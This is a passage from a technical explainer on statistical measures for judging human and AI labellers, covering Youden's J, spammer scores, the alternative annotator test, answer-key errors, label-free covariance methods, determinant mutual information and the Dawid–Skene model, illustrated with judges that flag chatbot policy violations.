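| Case 1, cautious | 47 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Case 2, sensitive | 50 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Case 2, cautious | 40 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.02 |

In the first case, the cautious judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the sensitive judge scores higher on balanced accuracy. In the second, the cautious judge scores higher only on accuracy. Collot and colleagues regard the sensitive judge as the right choice in both cases, but the cases cannot prove this because neither included a test of which judge ranked real models better.

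Their simulation tests this in 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The judges' true and false positive rates are random between 0 and 1, and the models misbehave in 1% to 50% of their responses. The best judge is the one that orders the most pairs of models correctly. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the best judge in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The average loss in the share of correctly ordered pairs was 0.033 with balanced accuracy and 0.067 with accuracy.

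The advantage grew as violations became rarer. When violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the answer key, accuracy did worst of the four, and its loss was more than twice as large as on balanced keys. The loss from balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

The simulation is a limited guide to real choices because both rates are random, so half of the judges are inverted and many of the others differ far more than two serious candidates would. It also leaves out kappa and the Matthews correlation, so it shows only that balanced accuracy beats three weaker alternatives. The sample sizes are unclear because the main text mentions 200 responses per model and 800 items in the answer key, but the appendix gives 2,000 for each.

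### Sampling noise

J determines how large a difference the judge will show on average, but not how much the results vary by chance. Suppose that two models each produce n responses and their true violation rates differ by a small amount Δ. The judge's flag rates will differ by JΔ on average. Each flag rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), so the standard error of the difference is about √(2q(1 − q)/n). Dividing the expected difference by its standard error gives

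Δ × √(n/2) × J/√(q(1 − q))

Only the last factor depends on the judge. It explains why a judge with a slightly lower J can be better at telling models apart if it flags few responses, since its flag rate then varies less from sample to sample.

On this measure, the judges' ranking reverses in the second case. The cautious judge scores 1.02 and the sensitive one 0.88, so the sensitive judge would need about a third more responses to separate two models as well as the cautious one does. In the first case the judges nearly tie, with the sensitive one at 1.55 and the cautious one at 1.53. If the models broke the rules in 5% of responses instead of 8.3%, the cautious judge would score slightly higher, at 1.64 against 1.61 (own calculation).

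At a given prevalence, J/√(q(1 − q)) ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation, because the two differ only by the factor √(p(1 − p)). A company that wants to separate models with a limited number of responses therefore has a reason to use the Matthews correlation, calculated for the prevalence it expects among the models rather than the one in the answer key. On a very large benchmark, random variation matters less, and the greater danger is that the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, which Collot and colleagues leave aside. A high J then helps, because it makes the true difference larger relative to that bias.

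The answer key contains only 50 violations, so the J estimates are imprecise. C's J of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. In the second case, the judges' J values differ by 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.04 if the judges err independently, so the difference is inconclusive. The comparison would be more precise if both judges mostly caught the same violations, but Collot and colleagues do not report the overlap. The first case is also inconclusive, with a difference of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.07 (own calculation).

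The most direct remedy is to add violations to the key. Changing the mix does not bias sensitivity or specificity, as long as the added violations are as hard to spot as the usual ones. With 500 violations and 500 non-violations, the margin of error for C's J would fall to about 0.04. The company can then calculate accuracy, kappa or the Matthews correlation by putting its real prevalence into the formulas above.

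### The alternative annotator test

Some tasks have no answer key, only labels from several people who sometimes disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace such annotators. It recommends using at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks, on each item, whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the remaining annotators' labels. The closer label counts as a success, and a tie counts as a success for both. The test then subtracts the model's share of successes from the annotator's. The model beats that annotator if the difference is significantly smaller than a margin, ε, that reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd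 workers. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Ties make the test vulnerable to constant labellers. In one of the datasets, three experts rated the consistency of 1,600 machine-written summaries, and 89% of their ratings were 5 out of 5. A model that always answers "5" ties with an expert on every item the expert rated 5. The expert can do better only on the remaining items, about 11%, so the average gap cannot exceed 0.11. This is well below the 0.2 margin for experts, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would pass.

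Something close to this happened with a real model, Mistral-v3. It gave 97% of the summaries a 5, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts' ratings, but it beat all three experts. The other five models had correlations between 0.52 and 0.62, but none of them beat any of the experts. Calderon and colleagues partly defend the result because these five models gave far fewer 5s than the experts did and so often missed the exact score. Even so, Mistral's ratings would be of little use to a company trying to find the inconsistent summaries.

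They fix this by weighting the items. The remaining annotators' majority vote gives each item a label, and the item counts in inverse proportion to how common that label is, so every class has the same total weight. Suppose three people label the 1,000 chatbot replies. Each finds 80% of the violations, wrongly flags 2% of the fine replies, and errs independently of the others. The table shows the results the test would give on average for A and C (own calculation).

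| Result | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator closer to the others | 2.6% of replies | 9.5% of replies |
| Labeller closer to the others | 2.0% of replies | 2.2% of replies |
| Gap without weights | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Gap with weights | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Without weights, both gaps are below 0.1, and A looks like the better replacement. With weights, A's gap exceeds even the margin for experts, while C's stays within the margin for crowd workers. The weights make the result less precise because it depends mostly on a few violations. The 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 222 equally weighted ones, and 100 replies would carry about as much as 22. Calderon and colleagues ask for at least 30 items before using their standard significance test, so a sample of 100 may be too small when one class is this rare.

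They also suggest ranking models by the average advantage probability, the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the other annotators as the annotator is. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used this figure because each of its 288 annotators had rated only ten pairs of texts, too few for separate significance tests. Without weights, ties affect it just as much. In the example it is 0.97 for A and 0.91 for C.

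*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, avoids counting ties. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and measure the change in Krippendorff's alpha. They repeat this on resampled items, and the model passes if they can be confident that the loss is less than 10% of the human disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a labeller that always gives the same label gains nothing when that label is common. In the example, alpha is 0.52 for the three people. It falls to 0.24 if A replaces one of them and to 0.34 if C does, and both drops exceed the permitted loss of about 0.05 (own calculation). C's labels are informative, but it fails because it raises five times as many false alarms as a human annotator.

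The permitted loss grows as people disagree more, so a model that guesses can pass if the human labels are close to noise. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model began to pass only when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They could check the test against correct labels on one set of images, where human annotators averaged 94% accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

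## Spammer scores computed from the confusion matrix

Youden's J is 0 for every trivial labeller, whatever the prevalence, but it covers only two classes. A company that wants its chatbot replies sorted into "fine", "mild" and "dangerous" needs a measure that works on a three-by-three confusion matrix. Raykar and Yu propose one, the spammer score S. It is 0 for a trivial labeller and 1 for a perfect one, so a high score is good despite the name.

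### Two classes

For two-class labels, Raykar and Yu square J to get the score:

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² = J²

The same number comes from measuring how far the labeller's confusion matrix is from the nearest matrix with equal rows, which is the kind a trivial labeller produces. C marks 80% of violations as violations and 20% as fine, and it marks 10% of fine replies as violations and 90% as fine. The nearest matrix with equal rows repeats the average of these two rows, 45% and 55%. Each of C's four entries differs from that average by 0.35, and the four squared differences add up to 0.49. A's and B's matrices already have equal rows, so both labellers score 0.

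Real labellers can score very close to 0. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a worker who marked 99.947% of general-audience websites and 99.153% of pornographic ones as suitable for everyone. That worker's J is about 0.008 and S is about 0.00006 (own calculation).

### Three or more classes

With K classes, the score compares the rows of the matrix two at a time. Let a(c, m) be the share of items in true class c that receive label m. For each pair of true classes c and d, one subtracts row d from row c, squares the differences and adds them up. The score is the total over all pairs, divided by the total for a perfect labeller:

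S = Σ₍c<d₎ Σₘ [a(c, m) − a(d, m)]² / [K(K − 1)]

Two rows of a perfect labeller's matrix differ by 1 in two places, so each pair contributes 2. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the divisor is K(K − 1). With two classes, the formula reduces to J².

A useful test case from Ipeirotis is the chief executive of the advertising technology company AdSafe Media, who rated websites more strictly than the instructions intended. In the confusion matrix below, the rows are the true classes and the columns are the executive's labels.

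| True class | General | Parental guidance | Restricted | Porn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Parental guidance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Porn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If 85% of the sites are for a general audience and each of the other classes has 5%, the executive is wrong on 73% of the sites, while a worker who always answers "general" is wrong on only 15%. But the executive's S is 0.75 and the constant worker's is 0 (own calculation). The executive mixes up only "parental guidance" and "restricted", and anyone who knows the matrix can translate the other labels back without error.

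S is also lower here because of a harmless inconsistency. The executive splits general-audience sites between two labels, which loses no information because the executive uses neither label for any other class. If the executive had called all of those sites "parental guidance", S would be 0.83.

### Ratings on a scale

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, extend the score to ratings, provided that the truth has only two classes. Their example is a radiologist who rates a lesion from 1 to 5, where a biopsy can later show whether it was malignant. Each rating from 2 upwards can serve as a cut-off, with everything at or above it counting as positive, and each cut-off has its own sensitivity and specificity. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate for all the cut-offs gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve, AUC, is the probability that a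 random positive item has a higher rating than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. The score is

S = (2 × AUC − 1)²

Suppose a judge rates the severity of the violation in each reply from 1 to 5 but uses only 4 and 5. If it gives a 5 to 60% of the violating replies and 20% of the fine ones, AUC is 0.70 and S is 0.16. If it gave every violating reply a 5 and every fine reply a 4, S would be 1 (own calculation). S therefore does not penalise a judge for bunching its ratings at one end of the scale, as long as it rates violating replies higher than fine ones.

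An S of 0 is less conclusive for ratings than for two-class labels. If a judge gave every fine reply a 3 and gave half of the violations a 1 and the other half a 5, AUC would be 0.50 and S would be 0, even though every violation could be identified from its rating. This judge is not a spammer under Raykar and Yu's definition, which requires each rating to be equally common in both classes. Comparing the distributions of ratings in the two classes would reveal the difference.

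### The expected-cost score

Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, had already proposed another way to separate a worker's recoverable bias from real error. Their method first uses Bayes' rule to turn each label into a posterior, the probability of each true class given that label. It then puts a price on the uncertainty that remains. In the form that Raykar and Yu quote, the price of one label is

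expected cost = Σ꜀ Σ_d cost(c, d) × r(c) × r(d)

Here r(c) is the posterior probability of class c, and cost(c, d) is the cost of treating an item of class c as class d. If every error has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the chance that two random draws from the posterior give different classes. In Ipeirotis's example, the posterior after a good worker's label is 99% for one class and 1% for another, so the expected cost is 0.0198. After a spammer's label, four classes are equally likely and the expected cost is 0.75.

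Averaging over all of a worker's labels gives the worker's expected cost, and the quality score is

quality = 1 − expected cost of the worker / expected cost of a spammer

A reply that labeller C flags has a 29.6% chance of being a violation, which gives a cost of 0.417. A reply that C passes has a 1.2% chance, which gives a cost of 0.023. The average cost across all replies is 0.076. With a trivial labeller, every reply has a 5% chance of being a violation and the cost is 0.095, so C reduces the cost by 20% (own calculation).

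With two classes, this saving equals the square of the Matthews correlation. The expected cost is proportional to the variance of the true class, coded 0 or 1, that remains once the label is known. The squared correlation is the share of the total variance that the label removes. The expected-cost score therefore depends on prevalence, unlike S. The table adds a cautious labeller that finds half the violations and raises no false alarms (own calculation).

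| Labeller | S | Expected-cost score, p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Cautious labeller | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

C ranks first by S at every prevalence, but the cautious labeller ranks first by expected cost when violations are rare, because most of C's flags are then false alarms. S is better for a company that wants to know whether a labeller can tell the classes apart and may later use that labeller on other data, while the expected-cost score is better for judging how informative the labels are about one set of items.

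On a given set of items, the expected-cost score has the same baseline for every spammer, because no spammer moves the posterior away from the prevalence. Raykar and Yu object that this baseline is not obvious, but it is easy to work out when class weights and costs are equal. They also count it as an advantage that the score can include different costs for different errors. Those costs affect the score only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the expected cost is r(1 − r) multiplied by the sum of the two error costs, for both C and the spammer, so the costs cancel out. Making a missed violation 100 times as costly as a false alarm therefore leaves C's score at 0.20 (own calculation).

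In Raykar and Yu's tests, the two scores ranked annotators similarly. However, their simulation used equal numbers of positive and negative items, the case in which the scores differ least, so it provides little evidence about rare classes.

Either score could be used to decide whom to keep or how much to pay. In those slides, Ipeirotis argues against a simple cut-off, because useful but imperfect workers lose their jobs and good workers have no reason to do better than the minimum. Ipeirotis instead proposes paying weaker workers less, based on how many workers with the same confusion matrix would be needed to reach the required quality. The choice of score would affect these payments. A labeller that reads half of the replies as carefully as C and marks the rest "fine" has an S of 0.12, a quarter of C's, but an expected-cost score of 0.09, nearly half of C's (own calculation).

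### High scores for harmful labellers

Squaring J removes its sign, so C's S would still be 0.49 if it swapped its two codes, and a labeller that got every item wrong would score 1. Raykar and Yu intend this, because inverted labels still carry information. In their simulation of ten good, ten random and ten inverted annotators, the random ones all ranked at the bottom by S, while the inverted ones ranked low by accuracy. In a real dataset, 39 annotators labelled 108 images as one of two species of blue bird. One annotator ranked last by accuracy but near the middle by S, apparently because they had swapped the species.

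The company cannot tell from a high S whether it still has to reverse the labels. The expected-cost score has the same problem, because applying Bayes' rule reverses them automatically. If the company uses labels that still need reversing as rewards, training favours the answers it should discourage. The company should therefore publish J with its sign next to S. With more than two classes, it can check that the largest entry in each row of the confusion matrix is on the diagonal.

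A labeller can also score well while missing the class that matters most. Suppose 40 of the 50 violations are mild and 10 are dangerous. One labeller labels all fine and mild replies correctly but marks every dangerous reply as mild. Another labels all fine and dangerous replies correctly but marks every mild reply as fine. Each confuses one pair of classes, so both have an S of 4/6, or 0.67. The last column of the table weights a missed dangerous reply 100 times as heavily as any other error (own calculation).

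| Labeller | S | Expected-cost score, equal costs | Expected-cost score, danger weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses "dangerous" | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Finds only "dangerous" | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

With equal costs, the expected-cost score is much better for the labeller that misses every dangerous reply, because dangerous replies are rare. With realistic costs, the other labeller scores better. A simpler check, which needs no costs, is to calculate J for each class in turn, treating that class as positive and all others as negative. For "dangerous", J is 0 for the labeller that misses every dangerous reply and 1 for the other.

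A single matrix can also hide differences between kinds of items. Raykar and Yu assume that a labeller's error rates are the same for every item in a class. Suppose C read only English replies and marked the rest "fine". If a fifth of the replies in each class were in other languages, C's overall J would be 0.56 and its S 0.31. C would look like a somewhat weaker labeller, even though it gave the same answer for every item in a fifth of its work. A separate matrix for each language would show the problem, but each would need its own known violations.

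### Scores estimated from few items

All these figures treat the confusion matrix as known, but in practice the company estimates it from an answer key. Chance errors in J can be positive or negative, and squaring makes them all positive. The estimated S is therefore too high on average:

average estimated S = S + variance of the estimated J

The variance is sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀, where the key has n₁ violations and n₀ fine replies. On a key with 3 violations and 57 fine replies, a fair coin would score 0.09 on average, although its true S is 0. This overestimate grows with the number of classes. A labeller that picks one of five labels at random would average 0.16 on a key with five items of each class. A's score is always exactly 0 because its answers never vary (own calculation).

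With two classes, the company can remove this bias by subtracting an estimate of the variance from the score. To estimate the variance, it uses the observed rates and divides by n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1 instead of n₁ and n₀. The corrected score is right on average, although it can fall slightly below 0.

To account for uncertainty in the scores, Raykar and Yu recalculate each annotator's score on 100 random resamples of the data, form a 95% interval, and rank annotators by its lower limit. Someone who has labelled only a few items usually gets a wide interval and so a low rank. This matters on crowdsourcing platforms. In one of their datasets, half of the 76 annotators had labelled no more than about 16 items each.

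Resampling fails, however, when a labeller has made no errors on a very small key. If the labeller caught all three violations and raised no false alarms, every resample with both classes would give an S of 1, and the interval would have no width. Yet a labeller with a sensitivity of only 0.4 would catch all three 6.4% of the time (own calculation). An interval designed for proportions, such as an exact binomial interval for sensitivity, would still have width in this case.

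### How many known items are enough

The answer depends on whether the company wants to catch trivial labellers or measure good ones. Three known violations are enough to make a constant labeller suspect. A would miss all three, whereas C would do so with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Of 500 workers as good as C, about four would miss all three, so the company should respond to a failure with more questions rather than dismissal. The company also has to plant the violations, because 60 random replies contain three on average but fewer than three 42% of the time.

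A test of three violations would not detect a labeller that flags everything, and would detect one that flips a fair coin only one time in eight. A test of ten violations and ten fine replies can detect both. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, C passes about 93% of the time. Every constant labeller gets ten right, and no trivial labeller passes more than about 2% of the time (own calculation).

Measuring a good labeller takes many more items. The standard error of sensitivity is √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁], where n₁ is the number of violations. For a sensitivity of 0.8, a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.16/0.0025 = 64 violations. To find them, the company would have to check about 1,280 random replies at 5% prevalence, or about 6,400 at 1%. At 5%, about 1,216 of the checked replies would be fine, which would estimate C's specificity with a standard error below 0.01, far more precisely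 than necessary.

Estimating C's J with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 1,320 random replies. If the company could choose the items freely, 112 violations and 84 fine replies would be enough, 196 in total (own calculation). But finding 112 violations at 5% prevalence means reading about 2,240 random replies, so the smaller key saves work only if the company has a quicker way to find them.

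A key needs a different mix of classes if its purpose is to correct an estimated rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies keys that correct a judge's estimate of how often a model is right. It finds that the number of items in each class should be proportional to the class's prevalence multiplied by √[r(1 − r)], where r is the judge's rate of positive labels in that class. If C's flags were used to produce a corrected estimate of the violation rate, the best key would have about 14 fine replies for every violation (own calculation). Small errors in the false positive rate would then matter most, because they apply to the 95% of replies that are fine.

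Sometimes the company would do better without a judge. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate a judge with the number needed to estimate a model's accuracy directly from a random sample. They tested 56 judge-model pairs on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. Calibration needed fewer labels for only six pairs on the text benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparison favoured calibration, because it ignored the work of finding correct and incorrect answers for the key.

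A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether using it would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it required four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

Human workers have limited time, so answering questions with known answers leaves them less time for new items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* for estimates of quantities such as prices and point spreads. Testing an automated judge on known questions takes little effort, and the same answer key can be used to score any number of judges. Most of the effort is the expert time needed to make the key.

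### Sampling rare items

A company can find violations faster by checking the replies that a labeller flagged. But an answer key made only from replies that labeller C flagged would contain none of the violations C missed, so C's measured sensitivity would always be 100%. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the replies into groups, checking a random sample from each, and weighting the results by group size.

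Suppose experts check all 135 replies C flagged and a random fifth of the 865 it passed. The table shows what they would find on average.

| True class | Flagged, checked | Passed, checked | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 | 2 | 42 | 50 |
| Fine | 95 | 171 | 266 | 950 |

Without weights, C appears to have a sensitivity of 0.95, catching 40 of 42 violations, and a specificity of only 0.64. Each passed reply stands for five, so the weighted count has 10 missed violations and 855 correctly passed replies, which gives the true sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 (own calculation). The same weights apply when the company uses the key to score other labellers, because otherwise violations that C finds easy would count too heavily.

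Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate of C's sensitivity is still noisy because it depends on how many missed violations are in the sample of 173 passed replies. If the experts find four instead of two, the estimate is 0.67. About 11% of the time they find none, and the estimate is 1. Checking more of the passed replies reduces this noise. The company can also form strata from several signals, such as a keyword filter and other labellers' flags, so that some of C's missed violations fall into a group that experts check more heavily.

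The signal used to group the items does not have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped models' answers by the models' reported confidence, which was often badly wrong, and the weighted estimates were still nearly unbiased because items were sampled at random within each group. The number of checks per group did affect precision. With 200 human labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of checks, and 2.46 when the number was proportional to the group's size. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points (own calculation), so stratifying with equal numbers of checks per group can be less precise than not stratifying.

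That result concerns overall accuracy, which depends most on the large groups. Sensitivity depends only on the violations, so a small group with many violations should get more than its proportional share of checks.

### Errors in the answer key

Experts make mistakes too, and when violations are rare, even a low error rate can make many of the violation labels in the answer key wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are violations, and that the experts mislabel 2% of the violations and 2% of the fine replies. They would correctly mark 49 violations but would also mark 19 fine replies as violations, so 28% of the replies marked as violations in the key would be fine.

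If the labeller's errors are independent of the experts' errors once the true class is fixed, the measured J is

measured J = true J × (u + v − 1)

where u is the share of the key's violations that are real and v is the share of its fine replies that are really fine. In the example, u is 0.72 and v is 0.999, so C's J appears to be 0.50 instead of 0.70, and its S falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Even a perfect labeller would have an S of only 0.52. With equal numbers of violations and fine replies, the same experts would lower C's S only to 0.45 (own calculation).

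This kind of error makes good labellers look worse, so a fixed threshold for S could exclude them. Trivial labellers still score 0. C's apparent loss is mostly in sensitivity, which falls to 0.60, while its specificity hardly changes.

A second expert could reduce the number of false violations in the key by reading the 68 replies that the first marked as violations. If the second expert has the same error rates and errs independently, fewer than one false violation would remain on average, and C's measured S would rise to 0.48 (own calculation). The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because ambiguous replies may mislead both experts. Drawing equal numbers of violations and fine replies from the finished key would not help, because 28% of the supposed violations would still be fine.

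Errors that the experts share with a labeller can inflate its score. If the experts saw a judge's verdicts before giving their own, some of the judge's mistakes may have entered the answer key as correct answers. Even a labeller that judges replies by length alone can appear informative if the experts tended to pass long replies without reading them to the end.

On matters of opinion, disagreeing with the key may not be an error. If the key records the majority's view, a careful annotator from a minority can have a low S. Fleisig and colleagues find that spam filters often remove annotators who disagree with the others. Before excluding a low scorer on such a task, the company should therefore look for signs of carelessness that do not depend on the key, such as long runs of the same answer.

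## Comparing labellers when there is no answer key

An answer key takes expert time to build, and a company may need to compare labellers before it has one. If several labellers mark the same replies, the company can count how many replies each pair both flagged. Two labellers who both respond to violations share more flags than expected by chance, while a trivial labeller shares only the number expected by chance with any other labeller.

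### The covariance of two labellers

Covariance measures the extra shared flags:

covariance = share of items that both labellers flag − q₁q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of items that each labeller flags. Labeller B flags 20 of the 1,000 replies at random and labeller C flags 135, so on average they share 2.7 flags and have a covariance of 0. A cautious labeller that also flags 20 replies, all of them violations, would share about 16 flags with C, giving a covariance of 0.013. Comparing each with C can distinguish this labeller from B, but counting their answers cannot, because both have the same share of flags and the same entropy (own calculation).

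The covariance has a simple form under conditional independence, the assumption that labellers err independently once the true class is fixed. Among violations, one labeller's flags then say nothing about another's, and the same holds among fine replies. The two labellers share extra flags only because both flag violations at a different rate from fine replies. For each labeller, the difference between those rates is J. The variance of the true class, coded 0 or 1, is p(1 − p), so

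covariance = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) derives the covariances of conditionally independent classifiers from their sensitivity and specificity and the class imbalance. A labeller whose Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0 has zero covariance with every other labeller. If two labellers have zero covariance, at least one of them is uninformative, and comparing both with a third labeller can show which. The formula does not hold if labellers share mistakes, as AI labellers often do.

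### Recovering J from three labellers

Suppose the company adds labellers D and E. Like C, both have a specificity of 0.90, but their sensitivities are 0.70 and 0.60. The J values of C, D and E are therefore 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows the covariances that the company would observe on average (own calculation).

| Pair | Covariance at p = 5% | Covariance at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.0200 | 0.105 |
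| C and E | 0.0166 | 0.0875 |
| D and E | 0.0143 | 0.075 |

Multiplying the two covariances that involve C and dividing by the third cancels the other labellers' J values:

J of C = √[cov(C, D) × cov(C, E) / (cov(D, E) × p(1 − p))]

At a prevalence of 5%, this gives √(0.0233/0.0475), or 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.6 for D and 0.5 for E. The company can then work out each labeller's error rates from the share of replies they flag, q:

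sensitivity = q + (1 − p)J

false positive rate = q − pJ

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives equivalent formulas for labels coded −1 and +1, a coding that makes every covariance four times as large as it is with labels coded 0 and 1.

The company can rank the labellers without knowing the prevalence. The covariance of C and E divided by that of D and E is 0.7/0.6 whatever p is, and this is the ratio of C's J to D's. The J values themselves do depend on p. If the company believed that 10% of the replies were violations, it would calculate J values of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.36 for C, D and E. The covariances and flag shares do little to narrow down the prevalence, because every value from about 3% to 44% gives all three labellers error rates between 0% and 100% (own calculation).

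In principle, the number of replies that all three labellers flag would distinguish a prevalence of 5% from one of 10%. With 1,000 replies and the same pairwise covariances, the expected number is about 18 at 5% and about 15 at 10%, but chance variation of about four replies hides that difference (own calculation). Ibrahim and colleagues also note that methods based on three-way agreement generally need many labels. Having experts check a small random sample of replies is a more direct way to estimate p.

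The covariances also don't determine the overall sign, because they would all stay the same if every labeller swapped its two codes. The company therefore has to assume that most of the informative labellers are better than chance. It can then identify an inverted labeller by its negative covariances with the others.

### Why a rare class weakens the comparison

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475 at 5% prevalence and 0.25 at 50%, so every covariance is about five times smaller at 5%. The noise also shrinks, because labellers flag fewer replies, but by less. With 1,000 replies, the standard error of C's J is about 0.14 at 5% prevalence and 0.04 at 50%. The company would need roughly eleven times as many replies to estimate C's J as precisely at 5% prevalence as at 50% (own calculation).

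An answer key for the same 1,000 replies would give a standard error of 0.057. The company would need nearly 6,000 replies to match that by comparing C with D and E alone (own calculation). Using more replies may still be better than making an answer key if the labellers are automated and expert time is scarce. More labellers would also reduce the standard error, because each one adds a covariance with every other labeller.

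### Determinant mutual information

Covariance works for two classes. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, extends the idea to any number of classes. The starting point is a table of the share of items that receive each combination of labels from two labellers. The determinant mutual information, or DMI, is the absolute value of that table's determinant. For two classes,

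DMI = |share both flag × share neither flags − share only the first flags × share only the second flags|

This equals the absolute covariance. For C and D it is 0.0375 × 0.7725 − 0.0975 × 0.0925, or 0.0200 (own calculation).

DMI is 0 when two labellers' answers are independent. If someone alters a labeller's answers without looking at the items again, DMI is multiplied by the absolute determinant of the matrix that describes the alteration. A labeller's answers are an altered copy of the true labels, so DMI between two conditionally independent labellers is the product of the class prevalences and the absolute determinants of the two confusion matrices. With two classes, the determinant of a confusion matrix is J, so this product reduces to the covariance formula.

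Kong uses DMI to pay workers whose answers nobody can check. The method divides the items into two groups. For each pair of workers, it tabulates their label combinations in a matrix for each group and multiplies the two matrices' determinants. A worker's payment is the sum of these products over all other workers. Honest answers maximise a worker's expected payment if the items are similar, the workers do not communicate and each worker uses one strategy throughout. With at least three informative workers who err independently, the expected payments also rank everyone by the squared DMI between their labels and the truth. For two classes, this is the ranking by J², so a worker who consistently swaps the two labels is still paid.

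The method needs only four items for two-class labels. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure of this kind can be estimated without bias from three or fewer items. With four or five items, squared DMI is the only measure that can be, apart from rescaled versions of it. The paper also gives a formula that uses all the items in a single table and has lower variance than any other unbiased estimate from the same number of items.

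An unbiased estimate from four items can still be nearly useless when violations are rare. The four-item score is 8/3 if each labeller flags two items and they either agree on all four items or disagree on all four. It is −4/3 if the four items cover all four combinations of labels, and 0 otherwise. C and D would get a nonzero score on only 1.2% of random sets of four replies (own calculation).

With more than two classes, DMI can be 0 even for a labeller whose answers carry information. The determinant of a confusion matrix is 0 whenever two of its rows are equal or one of its columns is empty. Of the two earlier labellers who sorted replies into "fine", "mild" and "dangerous", one never used "dangerous" and the other marked every mild reply as fine. Both had a spammer score of 0.67, but their DMI with any other labeller is 0. The strict executive who merged "parental guidance" with "restricted"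 would also score no better than a worker who always answered "general" (own calculation). Aznag and colleagues note that DMI detects a relationship only if the table has full rank, and they propose measures without this limitation, based on prediction scores.

The problem with rare classes also gets worse as their number grows. With 950 fine, 40 mild and 10 dangerous replies, the product of the prevalences is 0.00038, almost 100 times smaller than with three equal classes (own calculation). The company could instead calculate covariances for one class at a time, treating all other labels as negative.

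### The Dawid–Skene model

Covariances compare labellers but do not produce a final label for each reply. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from the late 1970s, estimates labeller quality and the final labels together. It gives each labeller a confusion matrix and each class a prevalence, and it assumes that the labellers' answers are independent given the true class. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating between two steps. In the two-class case, let μᵢ be the estimated probability that reply i is a violation, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if labeller j flags it and 0 otherwise.

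The maximisation step treats μᵢ as a fractional true label and recalculates the prevalence and each labeller's error rates:

p = average of μᵢ over all replies

sensitivity of j = Σᵢ μᵢxᵢⱼ / Σᵢ μᵢ

specificity of j = Σᵢ (1 − μᵢ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (1 − μᵢ)

The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to update each μᵢ. It multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by one factor per labeller. If labeller j flags the reply, the factor is sensitivity/(1 − specificity). Otherwise it is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. Raykar and Yu start by setting μᵢ to the share of labellers who flag reply i, then repeat both steps until the estimates settle.

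The table compares the model's result with a majority vote, assuming the estimates for C, D and E have settled at their true values (own calculation).

| Labellers who flag the reply | Estimated probability of a violation | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| C, D and E | 95% | Violation |
| C and D | 57% | Violation |
| C and E | 46% | Violation |
| D and E | 33% | Violation |
| C only | 6% | Fine |

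The model gives C's flags more weight because C finds more violations, and it accounts for how rare violations are. It automatically gives trivial labellers no weight, provided that it has estimated their error rates correctly, so adding one to the table would not change any probability.

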